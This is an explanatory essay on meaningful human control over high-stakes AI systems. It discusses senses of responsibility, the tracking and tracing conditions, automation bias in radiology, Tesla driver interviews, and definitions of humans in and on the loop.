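# Meaningful human control and causal responsibility in high-stakes AI

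## What do control, responsibility and trust mean in an AI-assisted decision?

Meaningful human control is enough control over an AI system that its behavior responds to human reasons and some person can fairly be held responsible for it. Hospitals, courts, carmakers and armed forces use software that recommends decisions or carries them out, and they usually say that a person remains in charge. Whether that is true depends on what the person knows, what they can change and how much they contribute to the result. These are separate matters, but everyday words such as "responsible" and "trust" make them easy to confuse.

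In a hypothetical case, a radiologist reads brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst. Software analyses each scan and marks anything suspicious before she writes her report. On one scan it marks an infundibulum, a harmless funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off. She would have reported the scan as normal without the mark, but with it she reports a probable aneurysm. A colleague threads a catheter into the patient's arteries to take a closer look, and the patient has a stroke, a rare but known complication.

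The error in this fictional case is realistic. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers each read 20 scans with and without AI, including one where the AI falsely marked an infundibulum. On scans where the AI raised false alarms, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The radiologist in this case may be easiest to picture as fairly junior, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions misled experienced readers as well.

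### Four senses of "responsible"

The question "Is the radiologist responsible for the stroke?" can mean several things, because "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four in a 1967 essay: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand what norms require and to act accordingly. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits Hart with exposing how often writers switched between senses without noticing. Research on automation tends to use a slightly different set. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish role, causal, legal and moral responsibility.

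Role responsibility means the duties attached to a position, whether or not its holder can influence the outcome. The radiologist has full role responsibility because she must examine the images, check the software's marks against them and sign the report. These duties do not shrink when the hospital buys a new product. The companies that sell such products want doctors to keep these duties. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) quotes an IBM consultant's assurance that the company's cancer software, Watson for Oncology, only makes recommendations and does not decide what a doctor should do.

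Causal responsibility is the contribution a person's action made, or can be expected to make, to an outcome. For this one patient her report was necessary, since without it nobody would have attempted a catheter procedure. Averaged over a year's work, her contribution is much smaller. Suppose the software marks 100 vessels and she reports 97 of them as it suggests. If the hospital sent the marks straight to the catheter team, 97 of the 100 patients would fare just as they do now. Every case needs her signature, but the results depend almost entirely on the software's marks. Douer and Meyer argue that anyone designing a system should care about this average, projected over future cases, because one past case is a poor guide to how much a person's presence will matter in the next thousand.

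They give three reasons why a person's causal share can fall far below their duties. The person may lack the authority to act, as when a hospital lets a radiologist query a mark but not dismiss it. The system may be too opaque for them to use the authority they have. Or they may have full power to override the system but still have little effect on outcomes, because the automation and the environment mostly determine what happens. People tend to miss this last possibility because nothing looks deficient in the person's formal role.

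Legal responsibility determines who must pay compensation or face a sanction, and it need not match anyone's causal share. *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) explains that in a German hospital, the head physician is responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment. Depending on the contracts, a court may hold the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all of them responsible for a bad outcome, and a patient can sue the attending physician personally for malpractice. Smith and colleagues point out that even when the employer pays, a lawsuit still harms the clinician professionally and personally.

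Moral responsibility is being a fitting target of blame, praise or a demand for justification. It is distinct from causation. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a child who runs down a hall and knocks a visitor into a valuable vase, which breaks. The visitor is partly the cause but is not to blame, and still owes the owner an explanation. The paper calls this answerability and separates it from liability to blame, which follows only if the explanation fails. By that standard, the radiologist must answer to the patient whatever the software did, because causing harm is enough to make someone answerable for it.

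A clinician who says "The software marked it" might be offering a justification or an excuse. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, cites an argument that would support the justification: a doctor who knows of a more accurate and reliable source ought to bring her verdicts into line with it. As an excuse, the statement means that the report was wrong but she had no fair chance of seeing why. Many hospitals and vendors would accept neither, because they expect the clinician in charge to catch bad advice. Smith and colleagues reply that this assumes she can catch it. If she cannot, she serves as a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

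### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces this idea from Hart back to Aristotle.

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists four things a person may need to be aware of before it is fair to blame her: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. The radiologist knew that she could have written "normal" and that a false alarm exposes a patient to a risky procedure, but she did not know that she was describing a healthy artery as diseased.

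Ignorance of that kind normally excuses a person, unless the ignorance is their own fault. If the hospital had circulated the software's false-alarm rate and she never opened the document, most philosophers would trace her blame back to that omission. They disagree about when she is to blame for the omission itself. Michael Zimmerman and others hold that she is to blame only if she was aware at the time that skipping the document was wrong, a standard that would excuse many careless people. Their critics reply that a babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and serves the wrong food seems blameworthy, even though she did not think of the allergy at the time.

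Opaque software makes innocent ignorance more common. Smith and colleagues describe a hospital that buys an aneurysm detector because it finds things that clinicians miss. When the software marks a spot where the radiologist sees nothing, she cannot tell which of them is wrong. She could ask a human colleague for reasons, but she may have no way of getting any from the software. Smith and colleagues concede that their argument loses some of its force if developers can build systems that clinicians understand. They doubt this will happen, because a full account of a complex system may be too long for anyone to absorb. Judges in several US states face a similar difficulty with the risk scores they use in sentencing and parole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), a 2016 investigation showed that the judges did not fully understand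 how the scores were produced, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

This excuse has limits, though. The radiologist can know that some of the software's marks are false without understanding how it works, and if she knows that, she can foresee that following every mark will eventually hurt someone. Because the software is opaque, she cannot tell which marks are false. That seems enough to reduce blame for a single error, but it is a much weaker excuse for a policy of never disagreeing with the software, whether the policy is hers or the hospital's.

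Nobody forced the radiologist to accept the mark, but she may have little control over whether she uses the software at all. Smith and colleagues imagine a national health body that approves a product, a hospital that pays for it, an insurer that expects doctors to use it and a patient who asks for it. The doctor is still formally free to refuse, but together these pressures make refusing hard.

Speed removes control more directly. The radiologist has minutes to think, and days may pass before anyone acts on her report, but a driver supervising an automated car has far less time. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car covers about 28 metres every second, so a driver who needs two seconds to understand a warning travels about 56 metres before acting. The driver may know what is going wrong and still be unable to prevent it, which is the reverse of the radiologist's problem.

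Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people are involved. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and inadequate follow-up of earlier accident reports. One operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person. Some philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where harm is caused through an AI system but nobody meets both conditions for being appropriately responsible.

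### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The patient was hurt because the radiologist relied on the software, acting on its output whatever she felt about it. An inquiry into the stroke might conclude that she trusted the software too much, but trust is an attitude. Trustworthiness is a property that the trusted person or thing may or may not have, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review by Raees and Papangelis (2026), reports that experiments on AI-assisted decisions generally treat trust as a perception that people report and reliance as behaviour that an observer can record.

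People may rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, found that students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied on the AI systems more, largely because of social barriers to approaching an expert. Similarly, a radiologist might distrust her software but follow it anyway because she would have to defend every disagreement with it.

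Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else. According to Annette Baier, someone who trusted can feel betrayed by a failure, while someone who merely relied can only be disappointed, as one is with a broken alarm clock. Hatherley gives the example of a burglar who plans his break-in around a homeowner's habit of leaving at nine every Monday. The burglar relies on her, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. On the accounts that Hatherley surveys, trust also requires either goodwill on the part of the trusted person or an obligation that the trust places on them. Software has no goodwill and cannot bear obligations, so he concludes that people can rely on medical AI but cannot trust it, and that "reliable AI" would be a better goal than "trustworthy AI".

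Not everyone agrees that trust requires more than reliance. On what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, to trust someone is to judge that the risk of relying on them is low, so a radiologist can trust software as she trusts a colleague. But these views also imply that a burglar trusts a homeowner whenever he judges it low-risk to rely on him. Which definition is right matters little for the study of control, as long as nobody uses people's feelings about a system to infer how they will behave when it errs.

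It is more useful to ask whether reliance is appropriate. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, as the radiologist did. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, which can be just as dangerous when the aneurysm is real. A good overall score does not prove that a person has this ability or has control, because someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 95 times in 100 will also be right 95 times in 100 without contributing anything.

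### High stakes and the origin of the phrase

How much this matters depends on the setting. A setting is high-stakes if a mistake can cause severe or irreversible harm, if someone's rights are at issue, or if there is little time to correct an error. The brain scan qualifies because a stroke may do permanent damage, even though a second reader would have had time to object. Criminal sentencing qualifies because a defendant can appeal but loses their liberty in the meantime. The stakes depend on how the software is used. If researchers ran the same aneurysm detector over old scans to count infundibula, a false mark would only add one wrong entry to a table. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, propose dividing authority along these lines, leaving routine data entry to AI, requiring human supervision for content moderation, and reserving the final decision for people in surgery and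 the use of weapons.

Weapons can combine all three features. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with an automated defence system called Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the cruiser's identification, because they thought Aegis gave the cruiser's crew information that they lacked.

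The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced it in a 2013 report on autonomy in UK weapon systems, and by 2014 it had become a central theme of United Nations talks, as Liu and Xu recount. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a general form with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that a system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. Tracing means that at least one person involved in the system's design or use understands it and is in a position to bear moral responsibility for what it does. Neither condition is specific to weapons, which may have helped the phrase spread to other fields. Writers now apply it to automated cars, surgical robots, diagnostic software and the systems that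 public authorities use to decide on citizens' claims, though it still has no universally accepted definition.

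## What conditions make human control meaningful?

A process can involve a person without being under meaningful human control. The person may lack the information or the options to change anything that matters, as when the job is only to press a button whenever a light comes on. Or the person may have real influence but misjudge what the machine can do. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) make both points, then adapt a philosophical theory of ordinary human action to explain what else control requires.

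### Guidance control

The theory comes from *Responsibility and Control*, a 1998 book by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They are compatibilists about responsibility: they think people can be morally responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes such as genes and upbringing. Libertarians about free will hold that responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes. A libertarian might conclude that no one is responsible for a decision once a machine takes it over, because the machine lacks that power. Compatibilists need not accept this, which makes their view a better starting point for a theory of control over machines.

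According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. The process that leads her to act must respond to reasons, which means it must enable her to recognise them in a good range of circumstances and at least sometimes lead her to act on them. An agoraphobic man who sees someone in trouble on the street may recognise the reason to go out and help but be unable to do it. The process must also be her own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. Someone who has been brainwashed fails this requirement, however sensibly he behaves. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets it, because she knows that the method is random and that she is still answerable for the result.

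Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend Fischer and Ravizza's idea from processes inside one person's head to processes that run through several people and machines. In the radiologist's case, the process includes her eyes and training, the aneurysm detector, the screen that displays its marks and the hospital's rules about who checks what. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

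### Tracking

Good results alone cannot show that a system tracks the relevant human moral reasons, because tracking also depends on how the system would behave in situations that have not arisen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take their test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if they would have believed something different had the facts been different. If a broadcaster shows last year's tennis final while rain interrupts this year's, a viewer who mistakes the old match for the current one may end up with a true belief about who won this year. But he does not know who won, because he would have believed the same thing if the other player had won.

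Image classifiers can be right by luck in the same way. Researchers described one that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. To track the difference, it would have to label both animals correctly against many different backgrounds.

Tracking requires that a hospital using the aneurysm detector would report an aneurysm if the bulge were one, and would leave the patient alone if it were a harmless infundibulum. In the radiologist's case, the bulge was an infundibulum and the hospital did not leave the patient alone. But a single error does not prove that tracking has failed, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept imperfect systems that are reliable enough for their purpose. A detector that wrongly marks one infundibulum in a thousand may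 track well, but a detector that cannot tell infundibula from aneurysms does not, even if infundibula are so rare that its overall accuracy is high.

Tracking requires a system to get the facts right and to respond to what people have reason to do about them. Suppose doctors learn that very small aneurysms are safer left untreated. They now have reason to leave these aneurysms alone, even though the arteries have not changed. If the detector keeps flagging them for treatment and the hospital keeps acting on the flags, the system no longer tracks the doctors' reasons, although every mark is anatomically correct.

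Changing the conditions in which a system operates can improve tracking, as can better software. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if it has a lane of its own. Similarly, a hospital could restrict its detector to the types of scanner it has been tested on.

### Proximal and distal reasons

People usually have several reasons for wanting a machine to do something. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio examined dual-mode cars, which can drive themselves or be driven by a person. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, quotes their example of a car that is about to steer right. The driver may want it to steer right to leave the highway, get home, go to bed early and ultimately do well at work. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a scale from proximal reasons, which are simple and close in time to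 the act, to distal reasons, which include plans, values and social norms.

A car can respond well to proximal reasons and badly to distal ones. For example, it might brake and merge smoothly whenever the driver wants, but also let her drive into fog at a speed that defeats her plan to arrive safely. An engineer who looked only at braking and merging would think she was in full control.

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) recounts a thought experiment by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio in which a driver called Lucy takes the wheel on her way home. The car's sensors then show an obstruction ahead and no sign that she is slowing down, so the car takes back control to prevent a collision. It overrides what she is doing for the sake of a more distal reason, her safety. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose a rule: the car should act on the most proximal reason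 that does not conflict with a more distal one. This gives the most distal reasons a veto, so it matters a great deal who chooses them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people will disagree about which reasons a car should track. Distal reasons matter most where nobody can review each step, as with AI agents.

### Tracing

Tracking concerns how a system behaves, while tracing requires a person who is in a position to understand what the system can do and to recognize that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

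The name comes from the older idea of tracing blame back to an earlier choice, such as a drunk driver's decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. With complex machines, the blame may trace back to someone else. Airliners have collision-avoidance systems that pilots normally obey in an emergency, when there is no time to think. Before flying, a pilot should check, or have others check, that the aircraft will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he did this properly and the system still failed, responsibility may lie with its designers or inspectors. Designers also have a duty to make such checks possible. For example, a company that sells aneurysm detectors could publish how often its product marks infundibula.

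The tracing condition requires at least one person to both understand the system and accept responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody means any harm and the necessary knowledge exists, but no single person meets the condition.

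### One condition without the other

The same thing could happen in the radiologist's hospital. Suppose its detector marks aneurysms, ignores infundibula and follows current treatment guidelines. Its engineers know when it becomes unreliable, but they think only doctors are responsible for how it is used. The radiologist accepts that she is responsible but believes the software is almost infallible, and nobody else both understands its limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The system then meets the tracking condition but not the tracing condition. Patients may do well for years, until the hospital buys a new type of scanner and nobody realises that the detector's marks are no longer reliable.

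Suppose instead that the detector often confuses infundibula with aneurysms. The head of radiology knows this from the test results but keeps the software because she is short of staff. She accepts that she will have to answer for any harm, so tracing holds. But she wants patients with healthy arteries left alone, and the system still sends some of them for risky procedures, so tracking fails. Some philosophers call this a control gap: the patients have someone to blame but are no safer.

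### Four properties for system builders

Neither condition specifies what an engineer should build. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021) therefore proposes four properties that developers can aim for. A group of engineers, philosophers, designers and computer scientists brainstormed them from the two conditions, so they are informed suggestions that still need testing. The hospital examples below show what each property might require in practice.

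**A moral operational design domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated system is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add moral limits, because a system can do things it ought not to do. For the aneurysm detector, the specification could state that a mark may prompt a closer look at the scan but never justifies a catheter procedure by itself.

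The people and the software need compatible representations of the situation and of each other. If the software marks every unusual bulge and the radiologist reads every mark as a probable aneurysm, their categories differ. The developer could give suspected infundibula a separate label.

**Responsibility must match ability and authority.** A hospital that holds a radiologist responsible for the AI's false marks must give her enough time to examine them and permission to dismiss them. If it cannot spare the time, it should shift some of the responsibility from her to whoever set the workload.

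The system's actions should be explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe an employer who sets a pass mark for video interviews that software scores without explaining the scores. In a hospital, the equivalent is the threshold at which the detector marks a vessel. The hospital could record who approved the threshold and have that person sign a statement of the false-alarm rate they accepted.

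### The Tesla interviews

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, applied tracking and tracing to cars that people were already driving. They reanalysed 99 of 103 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, excluding four conducted in German. Both systems can steer, accelerate and brake but require the driver to supervise. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average. The researchers had recruited participants mainly through Tesla groups on social media.

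To assess tracking, Suryana and colleagues searched the transcripts for passages about automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane-departure avoidance. For each passage, they asked whether the feature had worked as Tesla describes and whether the driver felt safe or trusted it. Blind-spot monitoring and lane-departure avoidance met both standards in more than 80% of passages, while emergency braking and collision warnings did so less often. The researchers attribute the failures partly to technical limitations, bad weather and poor infrastructure.

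For tracing, the researchers treated the driver as the responsible person, because Tesla does. The company had warned users of the Beta that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The researchers checked whether drivers reported staying alert with their hands on the wheel, being ready to intervene and accepting responsibility for the car. Drivers did not follow the safety instructions consistently. How well they met the tracing condition also depended on their confidence and on which of the two systems they used.

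These measures are only loosely connected to the two conditions. A driver can keep both hands on the wheel without understanding what the car can do. Treating the driver as responsible because Tesla says so does not show whether the driver is in a fair position to bear that responsibility. People who join Tesla groups may also be unusually enthusiastic about the cars.

Drivers' feelings of safety are weak evidence that a car tracks their reasons. In an earlier analysis of the same interviews, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) examined whether the car accelerated, braked, changed lanes and kept its lane as drivers wanted. It failed to do so in all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 where they felt safe. One driver felt safe because he kept his foot near the pedal and could override sudden braking.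 Another was impressed when the car chose a lane that did not look faster but turned out to be. Interviews also cannot show what the car would have done if the drivers' reasons had been different, which one must know to apply Nozick's test.

### Whose reasons count?

The definition of tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately left open whose reasons these are. For example, an automated car should obey traffic laws even when its driver would rather not, so it must sometimes follow legislators' reasons instead of the driver's.

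This makes the condition easy to meet in some cases. They describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They conclude that the weapon tracks the relevant reasons, since it does what she wants. A critic could object that the condition is a weak safeguard if an unlawful attack can satisfy it. They reply that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be good but does not guarantee it. The commander is to blame for the attack because she is in control of the weapon.

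That reply works for assigning blame, but it is less helpful to someone designing a system for people who want different things. Suppose a company sets its aneurysm detector to mark anything remotely suspicious because it fears lawsuits over missed aneurysms. The detector tracks the company's reasons perfectly while exposing patients to unnecessary procedures. We can say that it fails to track the relevant reasons only if we first decide that the patients' interests matter more than the company's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that calling reasons "relevant" involves a moral judgement of this kind. A hospital can use tracking to check whether its system serves the reasons it has chosen, but it needs a separate argument to justify that choice.

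### Normative or motivating reasons?

Veluwenkamp identifies another ambiguity, between motivating and normative reasons. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Someone who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative reason. Much of the literature on meaningful human control treats reasons as intentions and plans, which are closer to motivating reasons.

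He argues that this is a mistake. Guidance control was supposed to explain why an addict lacks control. The addict has plenty of motivating reasons to take the drug, since he craves it and believes that taking it will satisfy the craving. But he cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it. So if tracking is to inherit its plausibility from guidance control, it must concern normative reasons. The radiologist's case supports him. She believed that the patient had an aneurysm and wanted it investigated, and the hospital did what she wanted. A system that tracked her normative reasons would have left the healthy artery alone.

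Kozlovski objects with the case of a gambling addict who tells his automated car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. One reply is to use a moral operational design domain to stop the car from judging where passengers choose to go. Veluwenkamp could also reply that a person's right to make his own decisions is a normative reason for the car to obey. Both replies seem reasonable, but they require designers to decide in advance which mistakes people are entitled to make.

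Normative reasons create a further problem if tracking is supposed to identify who is responsible. Classical utilitarians think everyone has the same moral reasons, namely to do whatever produces the most happiness. If they are right, a car cannot track the driver's moral reasons rather than the designer's, because the two are the same. Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the account could reject such moral theories, but would lose many potential supporters. They could return to motivating reasons, but guidance control would then no longer support their account. Or they could use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to judge how the system behaves. He prefers the last option, and it seems the best of the three, since tracing already requires an identifiable person.

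### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to pick out one best option. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career has to be better than the other, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination. It also arises in medicine, as when a patient must choose between an operation that prolongs life but causes severe pain and a shorter life without pain.

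In such cases, a system that recommends the operation and one that advises against it may be equally responsive to reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale could show which was more responsive if each reason had a precise numerical weight, but Kozlovski doubts that such weights exist. He asks readers to imagine software that calculates the ideal punishment for mutinous soldiers by adding up scores for justice, deterrence and reconciliation. The software would produce an answer with false precision.

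Tracing also becomes harder. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another and gives the first patient's age as the reason. If equally serious considerations favour the second patient, the doctor still cannot explain why the first should have it. She would need to know how the designers weighed these considerations against each other.

Kozlovski discusses several remedies but thinks none is ready for use yet. Designers could define the goal more precisely, though their choice of definition would be arbitrary. They could also have the system make no recommendation in such cases, but this would make it much less useful if the cases are common. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests that people can give themselves a reason to choose an option by committing to it. Her suggestion points to a sensible division of labour, in which software rules out the clearly worse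 options and a person chooses among the rest. Tracking would then limit the choice without having to determine it. But the software would have to detect when reasons don't settle the choice, and it might present one option as clearly best when the choice is close.

### Is the term too ambiguous to be useful?

The philosopher Scott Robbins has analysed the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word to show its many aspects. Liu and Xu report that "control" alone can refer to many ways of directing a machine. They add that the phrase is hard to use in policy or legislation because it lacks a precise meaning. It does little to constrain a carmaker, a hospital and an army if they can all claim to have meaningful human control while meaning different things by it.

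Some of its defenders see this openness as an advantage. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, note that many governments quickly welcomed the term in talks on autonomous weapons. It gave them a common language and let them avoid the intractable question of what "autonomy" means. The handbook they introduce deliberately does not settle on one definition, since different uses call for different kinds of control.

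A hospital buying software needs a more definite standard than diplomats, who may find vagueness useful for starting a conversation. Tracking and tracing partly meet that need. A hospital can test whether its detector distinguishes aneurysms from infundibula, and it can name someone who understands the results and accepts responsibility. According to Suryana and colleagues, Robbins himself considers the two conditions a valuable foundation for design. But researchers can agree on these conditions and still measure them differently. In Suryana and colleagues' 2024 analysis of interviews with drivers, some felt safe at times when the car had failed to track their reasons. In the team's 2025 analysis of the same interviews, which compared safety features with Tesla's descriptions, no driver viewed a feature positively when it had failed to work as intended.

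Engineers usually use "control" to mean a causal relation in which a controller acts on a machine and the machine responds. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking depends mainly on a more abstract relation, which is how closely the system's behaviour varies with people's reasons. A car that obeys traffic law can track the reasons of legislators who have never touched it. Similarly, if the aneurysm detector tracked the radiologist's reasons perfectly, she could sign a hundred reports without changing any result. Tracing would still require someone to understand the detector and answer for it, but neither condition specifies how much difference that person must make to the results.

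## What causal role must the human have?

Tracking and tracing do not specify how much a person must contribute to a decision. One way to judge a person's contribution is to ask what would happen if they did nothing. Suppose the aneurysm detector drafts a radiologist's reports. At one hospital, a draft reaches the treating doctors only after she signs it. At another, it reaches them after ten minutes unless she cancels it. If she leaves her desk for an hour, the first hospital sends out no reports and the second sends out all of them.

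People might call her a "human in the loop" at either hospital, because the phrase has several meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces three. In aviation, the human in the loop is a user who must prevent harm. In the weapons debate, it is someone who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, someone whose input helps to train a model. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose replacing these meanings with definitions based on what the person's action causes.

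### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux define each role relative to a particular decision process in a system that is already operating. A person is in the loop if and only if no run of the process can effectively produce a decision without her contribution.

A default run of a process is one in which nobody outside the process intervenes. A person is on the loop if and only if every default run produces a decision and there is at least one possible run in which she intervenes and so prevents, modifies or overrides that decision, or changes the process itself.

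Someone who watches a screen but cannot change anything is neither in the loop nor on it. People can also have different roles in the same process. If a consultant's colleague signs a report and the consultant can withdraw it, the colleague is in the loop and the consultant is on it.

An older classification of automation does not capture this difference. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published an influential version of a ten-level scale on which the machine's authority rises step by step. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. On the scale this is one more small increase, but a supervisor who falls asleep blocks every action at level 5 and none at level 6. Baum and Laux regard their distinction as an addition to the scale, which still shows how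 much authority the machine has.

If the radiologist cancels exactly those reports that she would have refused to sign, her patients fare the same at both hospitals, and a measure of her causal share can give the same figure. The difference matters when she is tired, absent or slow. A process that needs human approval stops if the human does not act, while one that continues unless a human cancels it lets errors through, so the choice depends on whether delay or error does more harm. A patient with a suspicious bulge that has not burst can usually wait a day for a signature, but a car about to hit a pedestrian cannot wait for its driver's approval.

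An approval step may also let things through without approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a software check that stopped enforcing its gate when a program it needed was missing, a fault engineers call "failing open". A hospital could test for this fault by withholding the signature on a dummy patient's report and seeing whether the report goes out anyway.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the loop metaphor altogether. They accept it for remotely supervised robots, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine. But most decision systems have no such return path, and Wilson and colleagues think the phrase "human in the loop" is often used to reassure people without telling them what the human does. They also ask whether a machine acts unless someone stops it (a switch) or acts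 only when instructed (a gate), but they treat this as one question among many, along with what the person can see and whether her intervention has any real effect.

The terms for the human's role are not settled. *Metis AI* (2026) uses "human in the loop" for a person who reviews what an AI has already produced, and "constitutive" only for someone who performs the task herself with AI support. Baum and Laux call any necessary contribution constitutive, even a single click. Their definition makes it easier to test whether someone has a constitutive role, but it implies much less about how much of the work she does.

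### Three timings

A person on the loop can act at different times. Under synchronous control, she monitors the system as it works and can change a decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux illustrate this with an automated car. The car needs the driver's approval to change lanes, so she is a gate for lane changes. It reroutes around traffic unless she overrules it, so she is a switch for routing.

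Emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to intervene. But if she can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within legal limits, she has anticipatory control, because she sets the bounds within which the car will act.

Asynchronous control means reviewing what a system has done and correcting how it will behave in future. The driver would have this kind of control if she read the car's log every Sunday and changed its settings in response, though the new settings would affect only later trips.

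Control is synchronous if the human can act before a decision takes effect, however long that takes. If a hospital holds its draft reports until a consultant reviews them in the evening, the consultant has synchronous control with a delay. But if the hospital sends the reports out at noon and the consultant reviews them in the evening, the control is asynchronous.

Asynchronous and anticipatory control are harder to separate. Baum and Laux say that a person with asynchronous control reviews whether a past decision was acceptable, while a person with anticipatory control considers whether the limits on future decisions are right. But they require the person who sets those limits to be able to inspect the results and revise the limits, because a choice that nobody can revisit is ordinary design. So in practice the same person will often do both. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory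 Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop anticipatory control for AI agents and note that a similar position is called "human over the loop" in another taxonomy.

For Baum and Laux, whether changing a system's settings counts as design or as control of a running system depends on whose point of view is taken. They distinguish the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. If a hospital stops using its detector for an afternoon to change the threshold for marking a vessel, this is design work from the hospital's point of view, but for the company that sold the detector, the product is still in operation and the hospital is correcting it.

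Asynchronous control can easily amount to very little control. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. The assistant chatted with 159 statistics students, and each week the tutors gave feedback on at least five of the conversations. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before it affected students, so the team used it to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues classify the tutors as asynchronous humans on the loop. By Baum and Laux's definition, the tutors' feedback changed the assistant only through that single update.

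The tutors were unsure whether their interventions mattered, and redesigning the interface did not remove the doubt. Faas and colleagues conclude that the missing sense of impact is "not an interface problem but an oversight problem". A study of eight tutors on one course cannot show how common such doubts are, but these tutors' doubts seem well founded.

### Lane changes in law

Car regulators have had to decide whether a driver must approve a manoeuvre or only be able to override it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver confirms from those that the system initiates. Where possible, the system should give the driver at least three seconds' notice before initiating a manoeuvre. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 83 metres in that time. The driver must be able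 to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly what it takes to lift five kilograms.

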